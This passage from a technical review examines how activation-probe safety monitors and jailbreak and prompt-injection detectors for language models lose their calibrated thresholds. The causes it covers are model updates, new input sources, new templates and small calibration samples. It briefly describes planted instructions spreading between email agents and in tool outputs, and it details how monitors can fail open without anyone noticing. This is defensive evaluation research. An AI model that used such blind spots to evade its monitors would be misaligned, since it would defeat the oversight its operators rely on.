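| 2 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.001 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | +0.003 |
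| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.000 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.000 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 82.5% → 77.8% | −0.001 |
| 2 | Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.000 |

In the first phase, the threshold fails closed in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, it fails closed in two and open in one. AUROC never changes by more than 0.0058. In all ten comparisons where the threshold fails closed, the probe also flags more harmful prompts, because the update raised harmful scores along with benign ones.

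These counts do not give a failure rate for updates in general. Shire and Kim chose the cutoff of 2 after seeing the first scores. Four of the ten fail-closed ratios lie between 2.1 and 2.4, and for each of them the range across the random splits includes 2. The comparisons also overlap, since three of the nine in the first phase start from the same Llama-3-8B model.

But important changes can occur even when the ratio is near 1. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by only 17%. However, Shire and Kim also ran the probe on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The probe flagged 2.2 times as many of these after the update.

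### Two Mistral updates

The largest increase came from updating Mistral-7B v0.1 from base to instruct. On Aegis prompts, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is higher than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from the individual splits.) A service with 100,000 benign prompts a day would get about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

Detection doubled at the same time, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because scores moved past the threshold. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts again, detection fell to 35.1%, slightly below where it had started. Someone who tested the probe only on attacks, without resetting the threshold, could think the update had improved it. False positives rose most on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe reading a slightly later layer flagged 48% of XSTest's harmless prompts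 after the update, up from 5%.

The opposite happened between Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and v0.2. The false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its old value, and the detection rate halved, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.978 to 0.973. A company running this monitor would see fewer alarms after the update and could easily conclude that its users had become better behaved.

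This release also changed two settings that affect how the model handles word positions and long texts, so the new weights may not be the only cause. The base version of Mistral-7B provides some evidence against the settings as the explanation. It went through the same two changes between v0.1 and v0.2, and its false-positive rate stayed within about 1% of its old value at the layer the probe used. However, that comparison used different prompts and a different input format. This release is the only clear case of failing open in the main results, so it gives little evidence of how often updates have this effect.

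### Why the phases gave different counts

Several other things changed between the phases of the study, so it can't establish that thresholds break when a base model becomes an instruct model and mostly survive later updates.

In the first phase, Shire and Kim fed every model the bare prompt and averaged the activations over all its tokens. The instruct models therefore received prompts without the special formatting that marks a user's message in the chats they were trained on. In the second phase, Shire and Kim gave instruct models their usual chat format and averaged the activations over only the user's words. They also used more benign prompts to set the threshold, and only one of the two datasets. They selected the second phase's updates by a written rule before any test scores existed, but had no such rule for the first phase.

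Formatting could also explain part of the damage in the second phase, where three of the nine updates changed the text around the user's message. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a default system message that its predecessor did not have. Both of the phase's fail-closed results come from these three updates.

The results also depend heavily on how the probe reads the model. As a check, Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's update went from failing closed, with a ratio of 2.25, to barely failing open, with a ratio of 0.495. The Qwen2 update went from no damage to a ratio of 0.24. In total, three of the nine updates failed open and none failed closed. These probes also used newly selected layers, so the reading position may not be the only cause of the changes. Even so, an update can be called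 "safe for thresholds" only for a specified probe.

The kind of update may matter too. The last four rows of the table are late training stages, and their ratios all lie between 0.78 and 1.06. Shire and Kim also describe *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper under review that followed a 5% threshold through the training stages of two other models. It found that updates to an already instruction-trained model moved the threshold less than updates to a base model. This supports the idea that the kind of update matters, though the evidence comes from a small number of models.

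### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes with a simple model that uses only two properties of the benign scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Call these μ₀ and σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the update only shifts and stretches the scores, a prompt that used to score s now scores

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

This reaches the old threshold T if s was at least

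T′ = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁

The update therefore has the same effect on benign prompts as keeping the old model and moving the threshold from T to T′. Suppose benign scores had a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold was 1. If the update changes the mean to −2 and the standard deviation to 1.8, T′ is −0.5. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of the old benign scores at or above −0.5. This method counts real scores, so it doesn't assume they are normally distributed.

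For the second phase, Shire and Kim wrote down their predictions about the model's fit before any test scores existed. They applied the model to the nine updates at seven layers each, and in 90.5% of these 63 cases its predicted ratio was within a factor of 1.5 of the measured one. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because in most of the cases the rate had barely moved and almost any model would fit. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model met that standard 77% of the time, compared with 41% for a version with only the shift. In the first phase, where more rates moved, the figures were 86% with both terms and 27% with only the shift. Stretching is therefore an important part of how updates change these scores.

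The model needs the mean and standard deviation of the new scores on the same prompts whose false-positive rate it calculates, so nobody could use it to predict the effect of an update before running the new model. It also seems less reliable when scores fall. When Shire and Kim added artificial shifts to the scores, its predictions were close in only 66% of cases, and all the misses came from downward shifts.

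They also tested which kind of training shifts the scores. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers, it reached 21 times the target at the worst layer. A second safety dataset had a similar effect, but some of its conversations contained the study's own test prompts.

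The safety training moved benign prompts slightly toward the side of the probe that signals harm, while the general training did not. This might be why updates from base to instruct models tended to fail closed, since instruct training usually includes refusing harmful requests. The explanation is tentative because Shire and Kim ran each kind of training once, on one model. The errors were largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so keeping a threshold after a brief fine-tune is no safer than keeping it after a long one.

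### Updates judged by AUROC

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports that fine-tuning often lowers the AUROC of a frozen probe, which seems to contradict Shire and Kim's finding that AUROC barely changed.

Duan trained probes on two instruct models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The updates were mainly quantisation and fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. Fine-tuning used either LoRA, which trains a component added to the model, or QLoRA, which does the same with a quantised model. Duan called a probe stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70, and set these criteria before the main run.

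Quantisation did little harm. Only 1.9% of the 840 cases had a drop of 0.05 or more, and none ended below 0.70. Drops that large occurred in 43% of LoRA cases and 54% of QLoRA cases, and about one in seven fine-tuned cases ended below 0.70. The task also made a large difference. Over all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for requests to refuse. The study's 2,520 cases are much less varied than the same number of independent cases would be, because they come from two models, read at six layers with five versions of each probe.

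Both studies can be right, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and Duan did not measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold. An update that lowered only the harmful scores could make a probe stale by Duan's criteria but leave its false-positive rate at 1%. None of the probes in Shire and Kim's 18 comparisons are stale by those criteria, although 11 of the comparisons have damaged thresholds.

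Duan's reassuring result about quantisation therefore does not extend to thresholds. It shows that quantised models keep the order of the scores, but many updates that ruin a threshold would also keep that order. Shire and Kim mention an anonymous paper on pruning, a different kind of compression that sets some of a model's weights to zero. In that paper, the share of prompts that a probe flagged at a fixed threshold fell after pruning.

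The studies still disagree about how much AUROC falls under LoRA. The median fall was 0.037 in Duan's study and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference, because the studies differ in models, data, tasks and amounts of training. Their own results suggest two possible reasons. First, Duan used six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim used the layer where the probe worked best and saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106 at other layers. Second, Duan read only the last token. When Shire and Kim did the same, the change in AUROC for one OLMo update went from +0.003 to −0.048, almost enough to count as stale.

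### Simulated drift and real updates

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, in this case the activations at each comment's last token, rescaled to length 1. They simulated a model update by adding random noise to the embeddings and rescaling them again, then ran the old classifier on the result. With noise of 0.02 per entry, AUROC fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

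The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence. A linear classifier assigns high confidence to any score far from the midpoint, on either side. Noise pushes many scores across the midpoint but leaves them just as far from it. Someone monitoring average confidence would see only a modest dip, even though the classifier had stopped working.

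By Sahoo and colleagues' own formula, the noise changes the direction of the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly 1 degree they describe. The embeddings have 896 entries, so independent noise of 0.02 in each has a total length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6. The noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so the angle is about arctan 0.6. Even noise of 0.01 per entry, which they found nearly harmless, changes the direction by about 17 degrees.

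Changes of that size also occur in real updates, but with very different results. In Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the updates were distillations, in which a base model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model. The cosine between a prompt's activations before and after the update was 0.79 to 0.96, an angle of about 16 to 38 degrees. Yet a frozen probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011.

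The likely difference is that a really updated model processes every prompt with the same weights, so similar prompts tend to move together and can keep their order. The simulated noise is drawn separately for each comment, so it moves two nearly identical comments in unrelated directions. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may drift differently.

They also tried adding the same vector to every embedding, which is closer to a shared shift, and report that AUROC again fell to around chance. This is hard to reconcile with their formulas. For a linear classifier, adding the same vector changes every score by the same amount, so the scores should stay in the same order, except for a small effect of the rescaling. The simulation is good evidence that confidence can stay high when a classifier fails, but weak evidence about what model updates do.

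Tsatsos's distilled models do show the milder problem of a moved threshold. At their default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound alarming on the four base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Tsatsos also tested versions of these models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the originals, and he left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to be a useful test.

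### A moved threshold or a lost signal

A detector can get worse after an update for three reasons, and each needs a different repair. Training a new probe on the updated model helps to tell the reasons apart.

| What the update did | AUROC of the old probe | AUROC of a new probe | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the scores relative to the threshold | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | New threshold |
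| Moved the signal away from the probe's weights | Falls | Close to the original | New probe, or a correction to the activations |
| Erased the signal | Falls | Also falls | Another kind of detector |

Most of Shire and Kim's damaged cases fit the first row. New probes trained on the updated models had almost the same AUROC as the originals, with a median change of +0.002. Duan's stale probes mostly fit the second row. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

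The clearest evidence for the third possibility concerns a different signal. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether a model's activations reveal that it is about to predict the next token badly. The model's stated confidence already partly predicts this, so Carmichael measured what a linear probe adds. The measure is a rank correlation between the probe's scores and the model's errors, after controlling for the model's confidence and the length of its activations. Values up to 0.15 count as no usable signal, because probes with random weights or shuffled labels score around or below that level.

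The best comparison of model sizes uses Pythia, a family of open models that share their training data and general training method. Carmichael trained a new probe for each model.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Width | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.25 |
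| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.24 |

The signal is missing at 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters but present at 1 billion, so it does not simply fade as models grow. The two models without it are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the parts of a layer that combine information from different tokens). The signal is also missing from a second version of the 1.4B model, trained on data with duplicates removed. More flexible, nonlinear probes did not detect it either.

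Carmichael concludes that the architecture determines whether the signal survives training. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Two of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models have the same layer and head counts, so the two weakest models would match by chance about 1 time in 14. The effects of layers and heads also can't be separated, because the two weakest models are the only Pythia models with 24 layers or 16 heads.

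Early in training, the 1.4B model had a correlation of 0.31, as high as the 1B model's. Most of that correlation disappeared later in training, while the model kept getting better at predicting text and ended up a better language model than the 1B. So a model can improve on the usual measures while becoming harder to monitor.

Other families show no single pattern either. In Qwen 2.5, the correlation stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama, it drops from 0.29 at 1 billion to 0.09 at 3 and 8 billion. Mistral-7B has the same width, number of layers and number of heads as Llama-3.1-8B, but its correlation is 0.31, so training must matter as well as architecture.

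Shire and Kim's probe for harmful prompts had an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama-3.1-8B, so not all probes fail on that model. The lost signal concerns the model's own prediction errors, and a model can lose that signal while still representing whether a request is harmful. The practical loss may also be small. When the error probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20% of tokens, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.5% of all errors on Mistral-7B and 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Carmichael calculates that replacing the probe with random flagging would have given 13.0% on the small model GPT-2.

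A lost signal would be a serious problem for someone who resets thresholds after each update, because checking only the false-positive rate would not reveal it. A threshold can always be set so that 1% of benign prompts exceed it, even if the scores are pure noise. The monitor would then meet its false-positive target but catch only about 1% of harmful prompts.

### Changing the size of the model

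Shire and Kim, Duan and Tsatsos all kept model width fixed, so their results don't show what happens to a threshold when a developer moves from, say, an 8-billion-parameter model to one with 70 billion.

A probe moved to another model can fail even when both models have the same width. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers but were trained separately. The probes performed at chance, but software would run them without an error because the widths match.

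Bakker and Louizos then built a probe that can move between models of any size. They choose a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and run them through each model. For a new prompt, they join the activations from all layers into one list and measure its angle to the corresponding list for each anchor. With 300 anchors, each prompt gives 300 angles, whatever the model's width. They train the probe on the angles from one model and apply it unchanged to another.

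Moving a probe from a small model to a larger one worked well in one test. The probe had to identify correct answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Probes moved to the 1B model performed near chance. That may be because the small model represents the answers poorly, since even a probe trained on it reached only 0.682.

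AUROC again doesn't show how a carried cutoff would perform. Because angles cluster more tightly around 90 degrees in wider models, moving to the 70B model could squeeze all the scores together, and the old cutoff might then flag almost everything or almost nothing. Bakker and Louizos do give one sign that moved probes are weaker at practical thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 10%, moving a probe between models reduced the number of cases it caught by more than the AUROC suggested, particularly for unsafe content.

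## Experiments that change the inputs and keep the threshold

A threshold can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because its false-positive rate depends on the mix of benign inputs. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of benign cooking questions and 20% of benign chemistry questions. If 5% of benign traffic is about chemistry and the rest is about cooking, the overall false-positive rate is about 2%. If chemistry's share grows to 50%, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though every question still gets the same score.

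In Shire and Kim's experiments, the prompts stayed the same and an update changed their scores. The experiments below use the same model throughout and change the inputs. This kind of change is harder to notice in practice because nobody has installed anything and it may not have happened on a particular date.

### From one field of regulation to another

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) moved thresholds between 20 fields of regulation, including EU data protection law, US health privacy law and Google's platform policies. Their cases come from OmniCompliance, a collection of rules paired with scenarios that obey or violate them. The original cases also state the outcome, such as a fine, which the researchers removed.

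Their detector is a simple activation probe on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its direction is the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating cases, and a new case's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. For each field, they fitted a direction and set a threshold that flagged 5% of that field's compliant cases. They then applied the direction and threshold to each of the other 19 fields, for a total of 380 ordered pairs of fields.

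| Measure | Same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, never below 0.79 |
| False-positive rate at the 5% threshold | 5% | median 7%, 95th percentile 26% to 31% |
| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the two classes | 90.3% | 88.0% on average, 55.6% in the worst cases |

The typical pair stayed close to the target, but in about one pair in 20 the tool flagged more than a quarter of the compliant cases. Someone who checked the threshold in one or two new fields would probably see nothing wrong.

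The ranking transfers because the 20 directions are almost the same. By one measure, they contain about 1.5 independent directions, compared with 18 for random ones. The probe orders cases in nearly the same way in every field, but compliant cases in some fields lie closer to the violating end. Perhaps the probe responds to how much a scenario sounds like a violation, and lawful conduct sounds more suspicious in some fields than in others. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case and refitted the probe, its AUROC hardly changed (0.955), so it was not comparing the scenario with the rule.

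Small samples explain some of the spread. The smallest field has about 15 compliant cases for setting the threshold, and 5% of 15 is less than one case. The largest fields have about 100 for setting it and 100 for testing it. With samples that large, chance alone would push the realised rate to 11% or more about one time in 20, which is still far below 26%.

The good ranking also comes from cases that all share one corpus and one layout. A direction fitted on general safety data ranked compliance cases no better than chance, and a direction fitted on compliance cases did no better on general safety data. The finding that the direction transfers therefore applies only to related fields.

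Sadhu and colleagues also tested off-the-shelf moderation models at their default thresholds. The models caught only 8% to 22% of the regulatory violations, although some ranked the cases well. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.908 but an F1 score of 0.158. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and a perfect score is 1. Resetting the threshold with ten labeled pairs raised Qwen3Guard's F1 to 0.804. Developers had trained these models on content such as violence and hate, and at thresholds suited to that content, the models let most regulatory violations through.

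A shipped threshold can also fail closed, flagging too many harmless inputs, when the inputs change but the model stays the same. WildGuard, another moderation model, flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions and 75% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Real traffic is unlikely to resemble OR-Bench, but the gap shows that a single false-positive rate is hard to interpret without a description of the benign inputs used to measure it.

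### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set thresholds on tidy public datasets because real conversations are private. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested such thresholds on messages from real users. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then counted flags on 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of messages that people sent to chatbots.

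One experiment tested five detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The five include a linear probe and GradSafe, which works out how training on a prompt would change the model's weights and compares that change with the changes for known unsafe prompts. They also include HiddenDetect, which measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a direction associated with refusals, and windowed perplexity, which detects improbable stretches of text.

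The fifth, MTK, is an anomaly detector. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, designed it to work without any examples of jailbreaks. It stores the activations of reference prompts, half of them benign and half malicious. At each layer of the model, it ranks all the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and finds the k nearest benign ones. Its feature for that layer is their average rank:

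r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that lie closer than the j-th benign one. If k is 3 and the three nearest prompts are all benign, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and r is 2. If one malicious prompt lies closer than all of them, the ranks become 2, 3 and 4, and r is 3.

The values of r from all the layers form a sequence, and an isolation forest tests whether that sequence is unusual. An isolation forest repeatedly picks a feature at random and splits the data at a random value of that feature. Unusual items usually end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones, so fewer splits mean a higher anomaly score. The forest is trained only on benign sequences, so a harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind can also get a high score.

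Every detector in the following table had a 5% target. The figures are the rates on benign ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

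The realised rate exceeds the target in 19 of 20 combinations, and Tehabsim and colleagues report the same count on WildChat. A threshold estimated from 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of the smaller excesses could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would produce a rate above about 9% only one time in 20, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are above 9%.

They also checked several other explanations. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so sample size was not the cause. An automatic process had labeled the WildChat prompts benign, so some could have been real attacks, but removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little.

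Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe may arise because both learn from 800 benign reference prompts, 300 of which come from Dolly. New Dolly prompts closely resemble those references and score low, which lowers the threshold. But GradSafe and windowed perplexity, which don't use the reference prompts, also exceeded the target on all four models.

Thresholds set on real traffic did better. MTK's threshold, set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of other ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. Thresholds also transferred more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

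But the better thresholds caught fewer attacks. Average detection over 12 families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57.0% for MTK on Llama-2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% for the linear probe on Vicuna. The high detection rates under the Dolly thresholds had depended on flagging far more benign traffic than the 5% target allowed. HiddenDetect on Mistral was the one exception in the table. Its Dolly threshold had been too strict, and the new one raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

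Detection can also depend on small changes in the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one jailbreak family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. The family's AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, was 0.942. This can happen when prompts from one family have nearly equal scores, because lowering the threshold from just above those scores to just below them raises detection from almost none of the prompts to almost all.

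Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only MTK's reference prompts, resetting the threshold each time and keeping the attack prompts fixed. On Mistral, the detection rate for the same jailbreak family ranged from 0% to 100%. Someone who refreshes the reference prompts and confirms that the false-positive rate is still 5% could therefore not notice that the detector no longer catches one kind of attack at all.

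These results affect how to read published detection rates, since researchers often set and test a threshold on the same kind of benign data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates detectors for instructions hidden in an agent's inputs, picks its 1% threshold on the same benign set it uses for evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors. To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on data from a different distribution than the test data. For instance, one part of the threshold-setting data contained harmless non-coding prompts that tend to cause false alarms, while the corresponding part of the test set contained only coding prompts.

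### New templates for the same tasks

The change in inputs can be much smaller than a move to another dataset. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested DonkeyRail, a guardrail meant for AI agents that read each other's emails. An instruction planted in one email can spread if agents copy it into their replies. DonkeyRail therefore compares each reply with the emails the agent has read. It combines three standard measures of text overlap into a score between 0 and 1, and flags replies that score too high.

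Two language models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, each wrote 384 legitimate replies. The tasks were to acknowledge a message, quote it, paraphrase it or reuse it as a template. Xiao used half the replies to set a threshold and half to test it. The two halves had the same four tasks but differed in the wording of the requests and the format of the source emails.

The threshold was just above the fourth-highest score, so it could flag at most three of the 192 calibration replies, or 1.6%. It flagged none, so the four highest scores must have been identical, a small case of saturation.

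| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate calibration replies flagged at the new threshold | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| Legitimate test replies flagged at the new threshold | 15 of 192 (7.81%) | 69 of 192 (35.94%) |
| Legitimate test replies flagged at the default of 0.5 | 70 of 192 (36.46%) | 98 of 192 (51.04%) |
| Harmful replies caught at the new threshold | 1 of 19 | none to catch |
| Harmful replies caught at the default of 0.5 | 11 of 19 | none to catch |

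In this experiment, a reply counts as harmful if it led two later agents to follow a planted instruction, which was only to do a harmless sum. Raising the threshold above 0.5 removed 10 of the 11 detections on Luna and still did not keep false positives near their target.

In an earlier run by Xiao, by contrast, the calibration and test replies shared their request templates and differed only in the particular emails. The new threshold flagged none of the 192 test replies from Luna, but it also caught none of the 13 harmful ones. A test that reuses templates would have made the false-positive rate look under control. The two runs also used different mixes of tasks, and the later one changed both templates and email formats, so Xiao does not attribute the failure to either factor alone.

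The false-positive rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. At the default threshold, DonkeyRail flagged none of Sol's acknowledgments and all of its quotations and reused templates, so the rate would be about zero in an office where the agent only acknowledges messages and about 100% in one where it only quotes them. The overall rate of 51% mostly reflects Xiao's decision to make half the tasks copying tasks.

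Unlike the compliance probe, DonkeyRail also has a score that separates harmful and legitimate replies poorly. Many legitimate replies copy more text than the harmful ones do, so the AUROC between Luna's harmful replies and its legitimate test replies was only 0.64, and no threshold would make DonkeyRail a good detector of this behaviour.

Xiao also found an error that occurs even when the inputs don't change. DonkeyRail's public code estimated the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 by interpolating between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting the replies that score at least 0.5. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate for 19 of the 21 published versions of the classifier. For one of them, the reported rate was 50.0% and the true rate was 1.5%. The AUROC did not reveal the error because it does not depend on this step.

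### Too few benign examples and an infinite threshold

The usual method sets the threshold at the top 5% of benign scores, no matter how few scores there are. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a stricter rule for monitors of AI agents, which requires 95% confidence that at most a share α of new benign cases will exceed the threshold.

The safest threshold that m benign scores can provide is the highest of them. It is still too low if none of the m cases happened to come from the top α of the benign population. Each case misses that top share with probability 1 − α, so all m miss it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Gao's rule requires this to be at most 5%:

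(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the developer needs 59 benign cases. For a limit of 10%, it gives 28.4, so 29 are enough. A limit of 1% requires 299. These are the minimum numbers needed to set any threshold, and they don't ensure that the monitor catches anything. With more cases, the rule can set the threshold at a lower score, such as the fifth highest of 100.

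The cases must also be independent. One of Gao's four tests used ST-WebAgentBench, in which an agent works through a web browser and the monitor predicts whether its task will fail. The test runs produced 2,237 browser steps, but steps in the same kind of task resemble each other, so Gao counted task templates instead. The calibration data had only 23 benign templates. The highest of 23 scores has an 8.9% chance (0.9²³) of being too low for a 10% limit, which is more than the 5% allowed under the rule.

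Since no observed score qualifies, Gao's procedure sets the threshold to infinity. The monitor still scores every step, but no score can exceed infinity, so it never raises an alarm. Its false-positive rate is zero, which satisfies any target, and its AUROC is still 0.874. Gao reports the case as an abstention and warns against counting the zero as a success. Software that uses such a rule should also report that it has no valid threshold.

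Xiao's 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template get similar scores, the set behaves more like 24 independent cases than 192. Gao's rule requires more than 24 cases even for a 10% limit, and 149 for a 2% limit.

Having enough cases is not sufficient on its own. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent uses tools, some of which return planted instructions. Gao's monitor reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after a tool returns such an instruction and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a case counts as a false positive if the monitor raises an alarm on any attempt that ended safely.

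From 100 benign calibration cases, the rule chose the fifth-highest score as the threshold for the 10% limit. This gave 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate was at most 8.92%. On new user tasks, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.67%. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%. The failure was therefore almost certainly due to a difference between the two sets of tasks. Conformal thresholds, one of the approaches in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), offer related guarantees that also require new cases to resemble the calibration cases.

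At the 5% limit, the same monitor raised no false alarms but caught only two of 38 harmful cases. A version that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts but caught none.

Gao's other two settings are evidence that thresholds don't always fail on new data. A monitor for high-stakes conversations, with 69 benign calibration cases, had realised rates of 1.0% and 2.0% at the 5% and 10% limits. A monitor that predicts refusals, with 372 such cases, had rates of 1.8% and 8.7% at the same limits. Some of the refusal test requests also occurred in the training data, but the rates stayed within the limits after Gao removed those requests.

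A threshold can also change meaning when people apply it to a longer task. Suppose each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Real steps are rarely independent. With ten steps, the chance could be anywhere from 5%, if the same 5% of tasks cause a false alarm at every step, to 50%, if no task causes more than one. An engineer who sets a threshold on single messages therefore can't calculate from their false-alarm rate alone how many tasks it will interrupt.

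### Separating the possible causes

A realised rate may miss its target because of a new topic, a new source of prompts, a new template or a small calibration sample. The experimental designs differ in how well they can separate these causes.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same | Evidence on small samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues | Field of regulation | Corpus and layout of the cases | The worst rates are too high for chance in the larger fields |
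| Tehabsim and colleagues | Source of the prompts | Models and detectors | Equally small samples of real traffic gave lower rates |
| Gao, AgentDojo | User tasks | Benchmark, agent and number of attempts | Chance would explain the result only 0.17% of the time |
| Xiao | Request templates and email formats | The four kinds of task | Only 24 templates in each half |

Sadhu and colleagues come closest to isolating topic, since their cases share a source and a layout, but fields of regulation also differ in vocabulary and typical length. Tehabsim and colleagues control for sample size most directly, but curated and real prompts differ in topic, length, style and intent. Their result supports using real traffic to set thresholds, but it doesn't show which of these differences caused the failure. Xiao's design shows that new templates and formats may be enough to make a threshold fail when the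 tasks are nominally the same, though with so few templates chance may have contributed.

Even within one test set, a pooled false-positive rate can hide differences between topics. For comparison, Gao used AgentDojo to test a monitor that reads the visible text instead of activations. At the 5% limit, its overall false-positive rate was 2.7%, but all its false alarms came from tasks about the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

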